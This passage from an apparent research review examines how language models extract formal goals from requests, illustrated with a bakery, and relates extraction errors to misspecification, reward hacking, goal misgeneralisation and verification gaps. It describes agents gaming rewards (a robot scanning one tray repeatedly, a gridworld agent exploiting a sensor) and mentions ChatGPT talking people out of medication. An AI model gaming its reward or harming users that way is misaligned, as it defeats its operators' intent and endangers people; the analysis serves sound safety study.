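| School order reversed (x ≤ 10) | 20, 30 | (10, 15) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 |
| School order of exactly 10 | 20, 30 | (10, 15) | 10 only | 0 to 15 |
| No oven limit | 20, 30 | (10, 20) | 10 to 30 | 0 to 20 |

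Every wrong model differs from the correct one in at least one column. If the school's order is missing, the plan and the objective look right, but the summary also shows that the model allows a week with no loaves at all. The owner should object to that immediately. The factor-of-ten error shows in the value per batch. A real problem with thousands of variables would instead need ranges for a few meaningful totals, such as deliveries per customer or hours per employee, and someone would have to choose those totals well.

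Li and Hai describe how an operations researcher checks a junior colleague's model by asking, for example, whether the plan improves when the budget doubles. An owner can similarly ask what would happen if the school doubled its order or the oven broke down for a day. The system should answer by changing the data and running the solver again, because a language model that answers from memory would describe the intended model, not the one in the code.

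Other kinds of goals need different samples. For a planner, a picture of the final arrangement would show that block c is still on the table. For a reward function, a short video would show a humanoid throwing a package, even if its score was high.

### Would people notice a wrong goal?

The evidence on checks by people is much weaker than the evidence on automatic checks. Ge et al., She et al., Sadeghi et al. and Drossman et al. all tested their systems with simulated users. The experts who labelled outputs for Li et al. worked from the mathematics and code, which is different from an owner reading a summary. Zhang et al. say they haven't calibrated their comparison of statements against human judgement. None of these studies measures how often the person who made a request notices that the system has misread it.

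The benchmarks give reason for caution. Experts prepared or checked many of the problems, yet Xiao and colleagues found faults in at least 54% of IndustryOR. The OptiMind team's reviewers, faculty members and doctoral students, went through the team's three test sets four times. A busy owner will spend far less time on a summary, but will know things those reviewers didn't, such as whether the school would accept more than 10 batches.

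Automatic checks could make people less careful. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal warn that practitioners may rely too much on an automated approval and miss a flawed model that the check wrongly passed. A label such as "verified" is especially risky if the proof concerns two formal models and the owner takes the label to mean that the plan matches the request. It would be safer to state what the check covered, for example "the faster model gives the same plans as last year's model".

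An experiment could fairly easily test whether seeing the objective, assumptions and ranges behind a plan helps people catch errors. Researchers could ask business owners to describe a real decision, plant an error in some of the resulting models, and show each owner the plan either alone or with that information. They would then compare the share of planted errors that each group catches. They would also have to count how often owners reject a correct model, since a summary that makes people suspicious of everything would lead them to catch more errors without improving their judgement.

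## How extraction errors relate to other specification failures

An owner may reject a plan for reasons other than an extraction error. The request itself may have been wrong, even though the language model interpreted it correctly, or the optimiser may have exploited a loophole in a sensible formula. AI safety researchers have studied these failures under several names, and the checks described so far don't catch all of them.

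### Four gaps between a wish and a result

Suppose the bakery uses a robot to carry bread to the school. The owner wants the children to have fresh bread at lunch, and writes, "Deliver 10 trays of bread to the school by noon." A language model turns this into a reward function, and a reinforcement learner trains the robot with it.

| Gap | Where it lies | What happens to the bread | What can reveal it |
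|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | Between what the owner wants and what the owner says | The robot delivers yesterday's bread, which the instruction allows | Questions to the owner, sample deliveries |
| Extraction error | Between the instruction and the reward function | The reward has no deadline, so the bread arrives at three | Comparing the reward with the instruction |
| Reward hacking | Between the reward function and the behaviour that exploits it | The reward counts scans at the school door, so the robot scans one tray ten times | Counting the trays by hand |
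| Goal misgeneralisation | Between the training conditions and what the robot pursues in new ones | In training the school always had a green gate. The school repaints it, and the robot delivers to a neighbour with a green gate | Trials in changed conditions |

An instruction can be misspecified even when a language model extracts it perfectly. Yesterday's bread satisfies the instruction, so a model that translated every word correctly would still allow it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) traces many such errors to users' wrong beliefs about a robot's current state and abilities. The owner might not have mentioned freshness because they believed the robot could reach only that morning's trays. The researchers give a language model one description of the robot and another of what the user believes about it, then test whether the model can spot the difference and ask a question that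 reveals the user's real intent.

*When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a paper on diffusion models (the technology behind many image generators), distinguishes misspecification from measurement error. A scoring model can predict its target accurately and still lead to a poor result if the target misses part of what the user needs, or if the user's preferences change.

Reward hacking starts from a formula that looks reasonable. Door scans, for example, are a fair way to measure deliveries until a learner finds their weakness. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained only on a cheap sensor's readings found two independent ways to exploit the difference between those readings and the work it had done.

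Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward function measures the right thing. The robot would get no reward for delivering to the neighbour, but nothing in its training distinguished "go to the school" from "go to the green gate". Shah, Varma and colleagues' 2022 paper on the problem is subtitled "Why correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals". A mathematical solver avoids this problem because it works out each plan afresh from the formal model.

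Equivalence proofs, translation back into sentences and tests with changed numbers all compare a formal goal with the request or with another formal goal, so they can find extraction errors but not the other three failures. One failure can also hide another. A missing deadline does no harm as long as the robot happens to arrive at eleven, and the owner may notice the omission only after the route changes.

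### When a goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an optimiser pursues a goal that covers only some of the things a person values. One example is a service that ranks posts. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the stated goal is only revenue plus engagement quality.

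Suppose the service starts with little revenue or engagement:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Optimum of the stated goal | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete goal helps at first and then does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in some worlds the harm has no limit. Their theorem assumes that:

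- the person values every attribute, and more of each is better
- the attributes compete, so more of any one uses up a shared resource
- the stated goal leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each of the others
- the optimiser pushes the stated goal as high as it can go
- for any level of value u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that any extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable

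Under these conditions, the true value eventually falls to u or below, however low u is, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the stated goal among all states worth at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resource on an attribute in the goal raises the score. No state worth at least u scores higher than the first, so the new state must be worth less than u. An optimiser that keeps raising the score therefore has to leave the set of states worth at least u.

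The assumption about bounded sets is essential. Suppose a person values x + y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 10, and the goal includes only x. The optimiser can trade y for x without limit, but each trade is one for one, so the total stays at 10 and the person loses nothing. The damage comes from diminishing returns, where each further unit of revenue is worth less than the well-being it replaces.

The ranking example shows a limited loss. Under the squared limit as written, negative amounts would also use up resources, so the omitted attributes stop at zero and the value stops at 14.1. The bakery's loss may be limited for a different reason, since the omitted school order doesn't necessarily compete with profit. The theorem is best read as describing when omissions are dangerous. It doesn't give the speed or probability of harm, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly cautions that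 a defect in a specification doesn't establish a catastrophic outcome.

The proof works the same way whether the owner or the language model left the attribute out. The difference is that someone can find the language model's omission by rereading the request.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The optimiser could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the stated goal is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. Alternatively, the person could update the goal regularly. At each point, the goal should name the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

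(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the extra value U per unit of resource C spent on attribute i. In the ranking example this equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the stated goal names the right pair. At the middle stage it is 0.1 for all four, and the person should stop.

Updating the goal works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If the optimiser does waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. A solver has an advantage because the owner can revise the goal before anyone carries out its plan.

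A goal can also do harm by including something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a goal that gives a small reward for an intermediate step. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward, M, but commits the agent to a long stay elsewhere. An agent that remains at the intermediate step receives an average of M/20 per step. If the full trip takes more than about 20 steps, the trip gives a lower average reward, so the best behaviour under the stated goal is never to finish. The bonus for walking forward in the DoorKey task had the same effect.

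### Treating the stated goal as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should treat a stated goal as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as the definition of it, and should take into account the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava. Whatever value a reward function gave to lava, the robot would behave the same way on those maps, so her choice provides no information about lava. The method assumes that designers tend to choose goals that work well in training:

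P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing goals. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal.

The robot also needs a cautious way to use these probabilities. Suppose each step costs 1 point. One route takes five steps and crosses a square of lava, while the other takes nine steps and avoids it. The robot considers three equally likely values for the lava:

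| Value of the lava square | Route through lava | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | +5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −15 | −9 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the reward functions its designer might have intended drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case, so it goes around. In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took its given reward literally, even when no sensor reading identified lava. The task became much harder when the robot first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

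The robot's caution would also make it avoid the unfamiliar square if the square contained gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using the method well.

For an extracted objective, the equivalent of the training maps is the data the owner had in mind when making the request or approving a plan. If the formal model lacks the school's order, it still returns the same plan at today's prices as the model with the order, so the owner's approval of that plan can't show which model is right. When the cake profit rises to 45, the two models return different plans. A system that had kept both possibilities open would choose (10, 15) over (0, 20) or, better still, ask the owner. Choosing (10, 15) keeps any promise to the school, but earns 25 less than (0, 20) if there was no promise.

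To do this, current pipelines would have to store the prices and limits that applied when the owner approved the plan, as well as the objective. They would also need a list of plausible alternatives, because the method can't protect an order that appears in none of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, allows any set of possible true rewards whose probabilities a system can approximate, but someone still has to supply the set.

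Extraction also adds a second source of error. The formula for V describes a designer who chooses a goal imperfectly, whereas an extracted objective depends on both how the owner words the problem and how the language model interprets it. Language models tend to repeat the same misreadings, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

Inverse reward design was part of a wider move from writing goals by hand to learning them from people. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors concludes that this move hasn't solved the problem.

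### Do language models already know what people want?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of the specification problem easier than some researchers expected. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. MIRI researchers had often used stories about wishes that go wrong. In one, a person wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her.

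Barnett separates three tasks for an AI system: understanding human values without revealing them, providing a usable function for judging how good any outcome is, and pursuing good outcomes. He argues that GPT-4 was close to achieving the second, because anyone could ask it about an outcome and usually get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. It also generally followed the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the third task is easy.

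Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, the hard part is getting human values into a system's preferences, and the complexity of those values makes this harder even if the system can predict them. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misdescribed his post, which was about the usable function.

Another reply was that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, yet nobody thinks this solves the problem. Others pointed out that, unlike a person on the phone, a language model inside the system can have the context and advise on every decision. That seems a fair answer, at least for everyday decisions such as a bakery's, where a language model can look at every plan.

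A more serious worry is that strong optimisation will find the errors in a language model's judgement, which is a case of the optimiser's curse. According to one answer in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, the danger comes from the agent's own planner. If the function scoring outcomes is wrong about a few strange inputs, a planner that searches for high scores will tend to find those inputs. The same discussion gives the example of a book optimised to convince a reader that it solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Such a book would be convincing whether or not it was right.

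Some researchers respond that a system doesn't have to search so widely. If it generates 10,000 natural-looking images of faces and keeps those that a face detector scores highest, the images it keeps will probably still show faces. An experiment by Gui and colleagues on maths answers offers some support, because choosing from more answers did no clear harm when the scoring models were given the questions. But picking the best of a few hundred ordinary answers is a much weaker search than a solver's search over every feasible plan.

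Later contributions have mostly extended the argument about understanding and motivation. In *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that ChatGPT can explain that people with psychosis should take their medication, yet has talked some of them out of taking it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers little evidence for its central claim. The ChatGPT case does show that correct answers don't guarantee correct behaviour, but not how common such failures are.

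*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a view closer to Barnett's, arguing that language models learn values together with knowledge because the human text they imitate contains both. It concludes that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will never suggest using people as raw material. This may be true of the model's own suggestions, but in goal extraction a separate optimiser searches for the solution. A language model could easily have written the formula that led Dantzig's computer to recommend 500 gallons of vinegar, even though it would hardly have recommended that itself.

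When a request leaves a trade-off open, a model's default may suit some owners and not others, depending on whose values the model has learned. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares language models' judgements with answers to the World Values Survey and finds that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values.

Barnett seems right about the part of the goal-extraction problem he describes. Recent models rarely take a clear request in an absurdly literal way, and they can often supply common-sense limits without being asked. But many missing facts have nothing to do with values, such as whether the school will take more than 10 batches. In the OR-Clarify tests, language models often missed such facts even when they could question the user.

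A written objective also captures much less than the language model's judgement. The model may take into account why children need fresh bread, but the optimiser receives only the terms in the formula. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) similarly points out that nobody knows how to express "drive safely and comfortably" fully as one formula for a self-driving car. It proposes several partial goals instead, each with its own data and acceptable level of error.

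A language model could also use its wider judgement to review the plan after the solver has finished, which should catch the vinegar. The review is most trustworthy when the system runs it once and passes any objection to the owner. If the system keeps generating plans until the reviewer approves one, it selects for bad plans that the reviewer wrongly approves as well as for good plans.

### Proofs of safety depend on a specification

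*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing confidence from testing with mathematical guarantees. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model and the specification. Suppose the bakery wants its robot to stay out of the school playground while children are there, and a language model formalises this as "stay out between 12:00 and 13:00". A proof can establish that the robot obeys the formal rule, but if break starts at 11:45 one day, the robot could drive among the children without violating it.

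Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (one that would encode everything people might want in every context). At level 5, an AI system writes the parts of the specification and people audit all of them, which amounts to goal extraction followed by expert review. They also warn that a convenient stand-in for a concept like "harm" can stop matching the concept once a system optimises against it, so a specification for a powerful system may have to be very accurate.

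One of their requirements is that it must be possible, at least in principle, to satisfy a safety specification completely, which reduces this pressure. A robot whose goal is to deliver 10 trays by noon gains nothing by doing more once it has delivered them, whereas a robot whose goal is maximum profit always has a reason to keep searching.

A guarantee can sometimes include a numerical bound on errors in the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proved plan should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 90%. The calculation doesn't include the chance that the specification is a mistranslation, so the translation needs its own check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists specifying and validating the desired behaviour separately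 from building a system to the specification and verifying it.

Software engineers face the same problem. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses "intent gap" to mean the distance between informal requirements and what a program does, and lists how to measure the quality of specifications as an open research problem. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) covers translation into a logic that describes how signals change over time, and adds a round of feedback in ordinary language before verification. The feedback substantially improved the translations, though the benefit depended on the quality of the feedback and on the model.

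*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can pass verification even when its specification is wrong. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set includes 182 mismatched pairs of a requirement and a specification in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and all 182 pass verification.

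The tool uses two language models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, so that knowing the requirement can't bias the translation. The other compares the translation with the original English requirement. The table compares the tool with a single model call that is given the requirement, the specification, and a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. The Lean rows use formal statements of competition maths problems.

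| Language | Method | Faithful pairs accepted | Unfaithful pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Single call | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Dafny | claimcheck | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Lean | Single call | 70.5% | 95.9% |
| Lean | claimcheck | 87.4% | 88.4% |

On Dafny, the tool is better in both columns. On Lean, it raises far fewer false alarms but misses 11.6% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 4.1% for the single call. The single call might be better for a safety specification, where one missed error could do much more harm than several false alarms. The tool's advantage shrinks with stronger models. In a variant where the second model also saw the formal text, the strongest model gained almost nothing from the translation. Most of the errors came from deliberate edits, such as a changed constant or a negated statement, and natural misreadings may be harder to find.

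Formal mathematics has the same gap, because a checked proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not match the written theorem. The compiler does not detect such mismatches, so *AIProver* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to compare the two statements clause by clause. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a benchmark reference statement that experts later judged unfaithful and corrected.
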